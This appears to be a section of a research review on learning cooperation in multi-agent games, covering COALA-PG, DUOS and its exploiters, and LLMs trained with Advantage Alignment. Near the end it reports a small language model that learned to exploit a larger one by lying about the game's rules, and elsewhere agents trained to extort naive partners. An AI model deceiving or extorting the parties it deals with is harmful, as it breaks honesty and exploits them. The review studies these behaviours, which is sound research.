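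### Why agents need two kinds of partner

Training with a population of different partners can also produce cooperation, without a detective or a shared reward. In *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients*, Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024) trained agents that remember many consecutive episodes, so they can observe a partner learning. Their training method, COALA-PG, corrects an error in how earlier methods assigned credit for shaping a partner's learning.

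A naive learner usually plays B games in parallel and updates its policy on all of them together. One action in one game changes that update by only about 1/B, but the changed policy then affects all B games. COALA-PG therefore credits an action with

(1/B) × (payoff in the rest of this episode) + (average payoff over all B games in later episodes),

and adds up the resulting learning signals from all the games. Meulemans and colleagues found that M-FOS gives the current episode too much weight, which drowns out the benefit of shaping the learner.

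COALA-PG agents that trained only against naive learners learned to extort them. When two of these extortioners then trained against each other, both became cooperative. A mixed population of naive learners and COALA-PG agents also reached cooperation, without separate training stages, but agents in a population of only COALA-PG agents kept defecting against each other.

Naive learners give an agent a reason to stop defecting, because a learner that profits from cooperating will cooperate more in later episodes. They also give the agent a reason to extort them, because they accept unequal terms. A COALA-PG partner, however, updates its weights only after the series of episodes ends, so the agent cannot teach it during the series. If that partner is an extortioner, the agent earns more by cooperating, so two extortioners push each other towards cooperation.

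Without naive learners, agents that start by defecting never encounter a partner that changes in response to what they do, so they gain nothing by cooperating first.

The same reasoning explains why LOLA agents often cooperate. Each LOLA agent simulates a naive learner that starts from the other agent's current policy. With few simulated steps, this learner still resembles the other LOLA agent, so each agent in effect trains against both a naive learner and another LOLA agent. Meulemans and colleagues found that with many steps, the simulated learner no longer resembles the other agent, and the two LOLA agents try to extort each other and earn little.

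COALA-PG agents also cooperated in a game where players harvest apples that grow faster when someone cleans a nearby river. They shared the cleaning more evenly than agents trained by other methods and attacked each other less. They left more of the cleaning to naive partners, but those partners still earned more than they did with agents trained by other methods.

Lee and colleagues reimplemented COALA-PG, which has no released code. Their version extorted naive learners as reported but did not reproduce the cooperation in mixed populations. The cooperation result therefore still lacks independent confirmation.

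### Adapting within a single game

Several of the same researchers later obtained cooperation without naive learners that update their weights. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) trained agents on 100-round Prisoner's Dilemmas. Each agent played half of its games against another learning agent and half against a fixed strategy with random probabilities of cooperating after each possible outcome. The agent did not know which kind of partner it had, so it had to infer the kind from the moves.

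The random strategies taught the agents to identify a partner and move towards a best response within a single game. An agent that does this behaves like a naive learner even though its weights stay fixed during the game. The researchers tested what follows from this in three steps:

1. They trained an agent only against random strategies. It learned to find the best response to each one during play.
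2. They froze this agent and trained a new one against it. The new agent learned to extort it.
3. They trained two such extortioners against each other. Both became more cooperative, first within each game and then, as their weights changed, from one game to the next.

In the mixed population, all of this happens together. The agents ended up cooperating under two training methods, with ten runs each. When Weis and colleagues removed the random strategies, the agents fell into mutual defection. Variety among partners was not enough by itself, because the agents also fell into mutual defection when the researchers told each one who its partner was, so that it no longer had to learn about its partner during play.

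The experiment is better evidence for cooperation among agents that train together than for resistance to exploitation by outsiders. An agent that adapts quickly to strangers may still be exploitable by a stranger that has learned to take advantage of this adaptation, as the frozen agent was.

### DUOS and its exploiters

Lee and colleagues trained their agent against opponents built to exploit it. Their method, DUOS, learns a rule for updating a policy instead of learning the policy itself. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a DUOS agent starts with random probabilities of cooperating in the first round and after each of the four possible outcomes. It keeps these probabilities fixed for a 20-round match.

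After the match, a second network computes how much to raise or lower each probability, using only the agent's own payoff table, its current probabilities, what happened in the match and a memory of earlier matches. It does not need the opponent's payoffs, policy or learning rule.

Lee and colleagues train the network over lifetimes of 100 matches by adding random noise to its updates and reinforcing the changes that lead to higher payoffs later in the lifetime. At first, 40% of the training weight goes to games against copies of itself, 40% to games against naive learners, and the remaining 20% to games against opponents that almost always cooperate or almost always defect. In games against copies, each copy's reward is the average of both payoffs, so the training rewards cooperation directly, as in BRS.

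Six further rounds then make the rule harder to exploit. In each round:

1. Lee and colleagues freeze the rule and train a new exploiter against it. The exploiter sees DUOS's current policy before every match and maximises its own payoff over the whole lifetime.
2. They test all earlier versions of the rule against all exploiters so far, and choose the mix of exploiters that holds even the best of those versions to the lowest payoff.
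3. They resume training the rule, with 30% of the weight on this mix and the rest on copies, naive learners and fixed strategies such as tit-for-tat.

Lee and colleagues then entered DUOS in tournaments in five games, with 50 matches per pairing in the four matrix games. In their version of Chicken, two players who swerve earn 3 each. If only one swerves, that player earns 1 and the other earns 4. If they crash, both earn 0. DUOS played Chicken with the rule it had learned in the Prisoner's Dilemma. The table shows average payoffs per round, with DUOS's payoff first.

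| Opponent | Prisoner's Dilemma | Chicken |
|---|---|---|
| Another DUOS agent | 2.93, 2.93 | 2.92, 2.92 |
| Naive learner | 3.96, 0.90 | 3.51, 1.74 |
| LOLA (version that estimates the opponent's policy) | 2.58, 2.76 | 2.44, 2.54 |
| Reciprocator | 2.53, 1.82 | 2.48, 1.83 |
| Shaper | 1.93, 2.13 | 0.07, 0.27 |
| M-FOS | 1.73, 2.00 | 0.11, 0.30 |

By the last match of the Prisoner's Dilemma, the naive learner cooperated in 92.9% of rounds and DUOS in only 16.4%. When copies of DUOS played each other, cooperation reached 99.8% in the final rounds.

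Lee and colleagues tested whether DUOS's final policy alone explained the naive learner's behaviour by replaying the games with that policy fixed from the first match. The naive learner then ended up cooperating in only 14.1% of rounds, and DUOS averaged 1.42 instead of 3.96. DUOS therefore exploited the learner by changing its policy over time, as other shapers do.

DUOS had the highest average score in the Prisoner's Dilemma, although it earned less than its opponent in six of its eight pairings. It limited its losses to the other shapers but did not reach full cooperation with any of them. Its near-perfect cooperation with copies of itself is therefore poor evidence that it can cooperate with unfamiliar, capable agents.

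Such rankings also depend on which agents take part. Leaving out the games against the naive learner would cut DUOS's lead over LOLA in the Prisoner's Dilemma from 0.22 to 0.10 per round. *CoopEval* (2026), a benchmark of language models in social dilemmas, measures each model only relative to a population because general-sum games have no independent standard of performance. It scores models against an even mix of all the models tested, and again after 1,000 steps of simulated selection that favours successful models.

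DUOS ranked first on average across the five games, but its rule did not scale well. In the Coin Game, the rule became an ordinary reinforcement-learning update with no sign of shaping, and DUOS ranked third of five.

### What the exploiters achieved

Lee and colleagues measured exploitability by training a new exploiter against the finished rule, then subtracting what a reference strategy earned against the same rule from what the exploiter earned. The reference strategy played heads and tails with equal probability in matching pennies and tit-for-tat in the other games.

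| Game | Exploitability before the six rounds | After | 95% interval for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching pennies | 0.376 | 0.144 | −0.292 to −0.171 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 0.106 | 0.078 | −0.114 to +0.057 |

The large improvement is in matching pennies, a zero-sum game in which cooperation gains nothing. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the change could easily be due to chance, and the six rounds made no clear difference to DUOS's tournament score either.

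One possible reason is that the method's mix of exploiters favours those that lower DUOS's payoff the most. In a zero-sum game, these are also the ones that gain the most, but in the Prisoner's Dilemma an opponent can hurt DUOS without profiting from it. The rule was also less exploitable there to begin with, so the training had less exploitability to remove.

### The price of not yielding

In Chicken, M-FOS and Shaper drive straight and DUOS does not swerve, so the players mostly crash. DUOS earns about 0.1 per round, although it could guarantee itself 1 by swerving. It probably doesn't swerve because its rule comes from the Prisoner's Dilemma, where the best response to a defector is to defect.

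Lee and colleagues also trained a version of DUOS on Chicken, and this version learned to yield. They compared the two versions in a tournament of six players that did not include Shaper.

| | Trained on the Prisoner's Dilemma | Trained on Chicken |
|---|---|---|
| Earns against M-FOS | 0.11 | 0.98 |
| M-FOS earns | 0.30 | 3.87 |
| Exploitability | 0.020 | 0.885 |
| Average tournament score | 1.81 | 2.11 |
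| Rank | 1st | 3rd |

The version that crashes looks almost unexploitable because exploitability measures only what the opponent gains. It also ranks higher because crashing lowers its rivals' scores, but the version that yields gets a higher payoff for its user.

Refusing to yield thus costs DUOS 0.87 per round against M-FOS and costs M-FOS 3.57. This buys nothing in the tournament, because M-FOS had finished its training against naive learners and kept driving straight. If a share p of such opponents gave up and swerved along with DUOS, refusing would earn

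3p + 0.11(1 − p),

which is more than 0.98 if p is above about 30%.

DUOS also gives up more payoff than it needs to. Against an opponent that always drives straight, a learner that swerves in a share x of rounds earns x, and the opponent earns 4x. If x is just below three quarters, the opponent earns less than the 3 it could get from mutual swerving, so it no longer gains by bullying. The learner still earns almost 0.75, only about 0.25 less than if it always swerved. This strategy is worthwhile if at least about one in nine opponents switch to swerving, provided that the learner reliably swerves with those that do.

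### Language models

Large language models start out more cooperative than untrained networks, but further training can remove this tendency. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen, Llama and Gemma models with ordinary reinforcement learning in three games, and all the models became greedy.

In each round of Trust-and-Split, one of the games, two players divide ten coins. Each player gets a private rock, paper or scissors hand, and a coin is worth 10 points to the player with the winning hand and 1 point to the other. The players exchange free-form messages and then simultaneously state how many coins they want. If the requests total more than ten, the players share the coins in proportion to their requests. If both ask for all ten, they get five each and average 27.5 points. If they tell the truth about their hands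 and give every coin to the player who values it more, they average 50.

To teach reciprocity, Piche and colleagues adapted a method called Advantage Alignment. An action's advantage for a player is how much more the player can expect to earn after that action than it would on average. Ordinary training reinforces each action in proportion to Aₜ, its advantage for the agent at time t. Advantage Alignment uses

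Aₜ + βγ · A′ₜ · Σₖ γᵗ⁻ᵏ Aₖ, over all earlier times k,

where A′ₜ is the action's advantage for the partner, γ discounts the more distant past and β sets the strength of the effect. If the agent has done well recently, the extra term reinforces actions that help the partner, and if it has done badly, actions that hurt the partner. Reciprocator's bonus works in a similar way. The agent also trains against older versions of itself, and it needs the partner's rewards only during training.

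The table shows average points per round in Trust-and-Split. Piche and colleagues trained the greedy model to maximise its own payoff and the cooperative model to maximise the joint payoff.

| First player | Second player | First earns | Second earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | Greedy | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| Cooperative | Cooperative | 49.9 | 49.9 |
| Cooperative | Greedy | 17.5 | 50.6 |
| Advantage Alignment | Advantage Alignment | 41.6 | 41.6 |
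| Advantage Alignment | Greedy | 26.2 | 30.0 |
| Advantage Alignment | Cooperative | 44.9 | 37.1 |

The reciprocal agent loses little to a greedy one and gets most of the gains from cooperating with a copy of itself. It also takes some advantage of partners that always cooperate. Prompting an untrained model to play tit-for-tat worked in the Prisoner's Dilemma but did not produce robust cooperation in the other two games.

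A harder test was to train a new model against a fixed one. A Qwen model with 7 billion parameters learned to exploit GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger model from OpenAI, partly by lying about the rules. When it held scissors against rock, it claimed that scissors beat rock and that it should get more coins, and GPT-OSS-120B went along with this. A single run against GPT-5 nano gave a similar result. Both exploited models used little reasoning, so a model that reasons for longer might be harder to fool. When Piche and colleagues trained new models against the reciprocal agent instead, the new models learned to cooperate.

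The training is less reliable. Two of eight runs ended in greedy play, and all three attempts with another model, OLMo 3, failed and produced malformed text. In six runs, Lee and colleagues could not reproduce an earlier Advantage Alignment result with small networks in the Prisoner's Dilemma. They had to rebuild the method because the code for that experiment has not been released.

None of the three games forces the agent to choose between yielding and crashing. In Trust-and-Split, asking for all the coins is the best reply to a greedy partner, so the agent loses almost nothing by retaliating, as in the Prisoner's Dilemma. A model that has learned to retaliate in such games could repeat DUOS's mistake in a negotiation where both sides lose the deal if it holds out.
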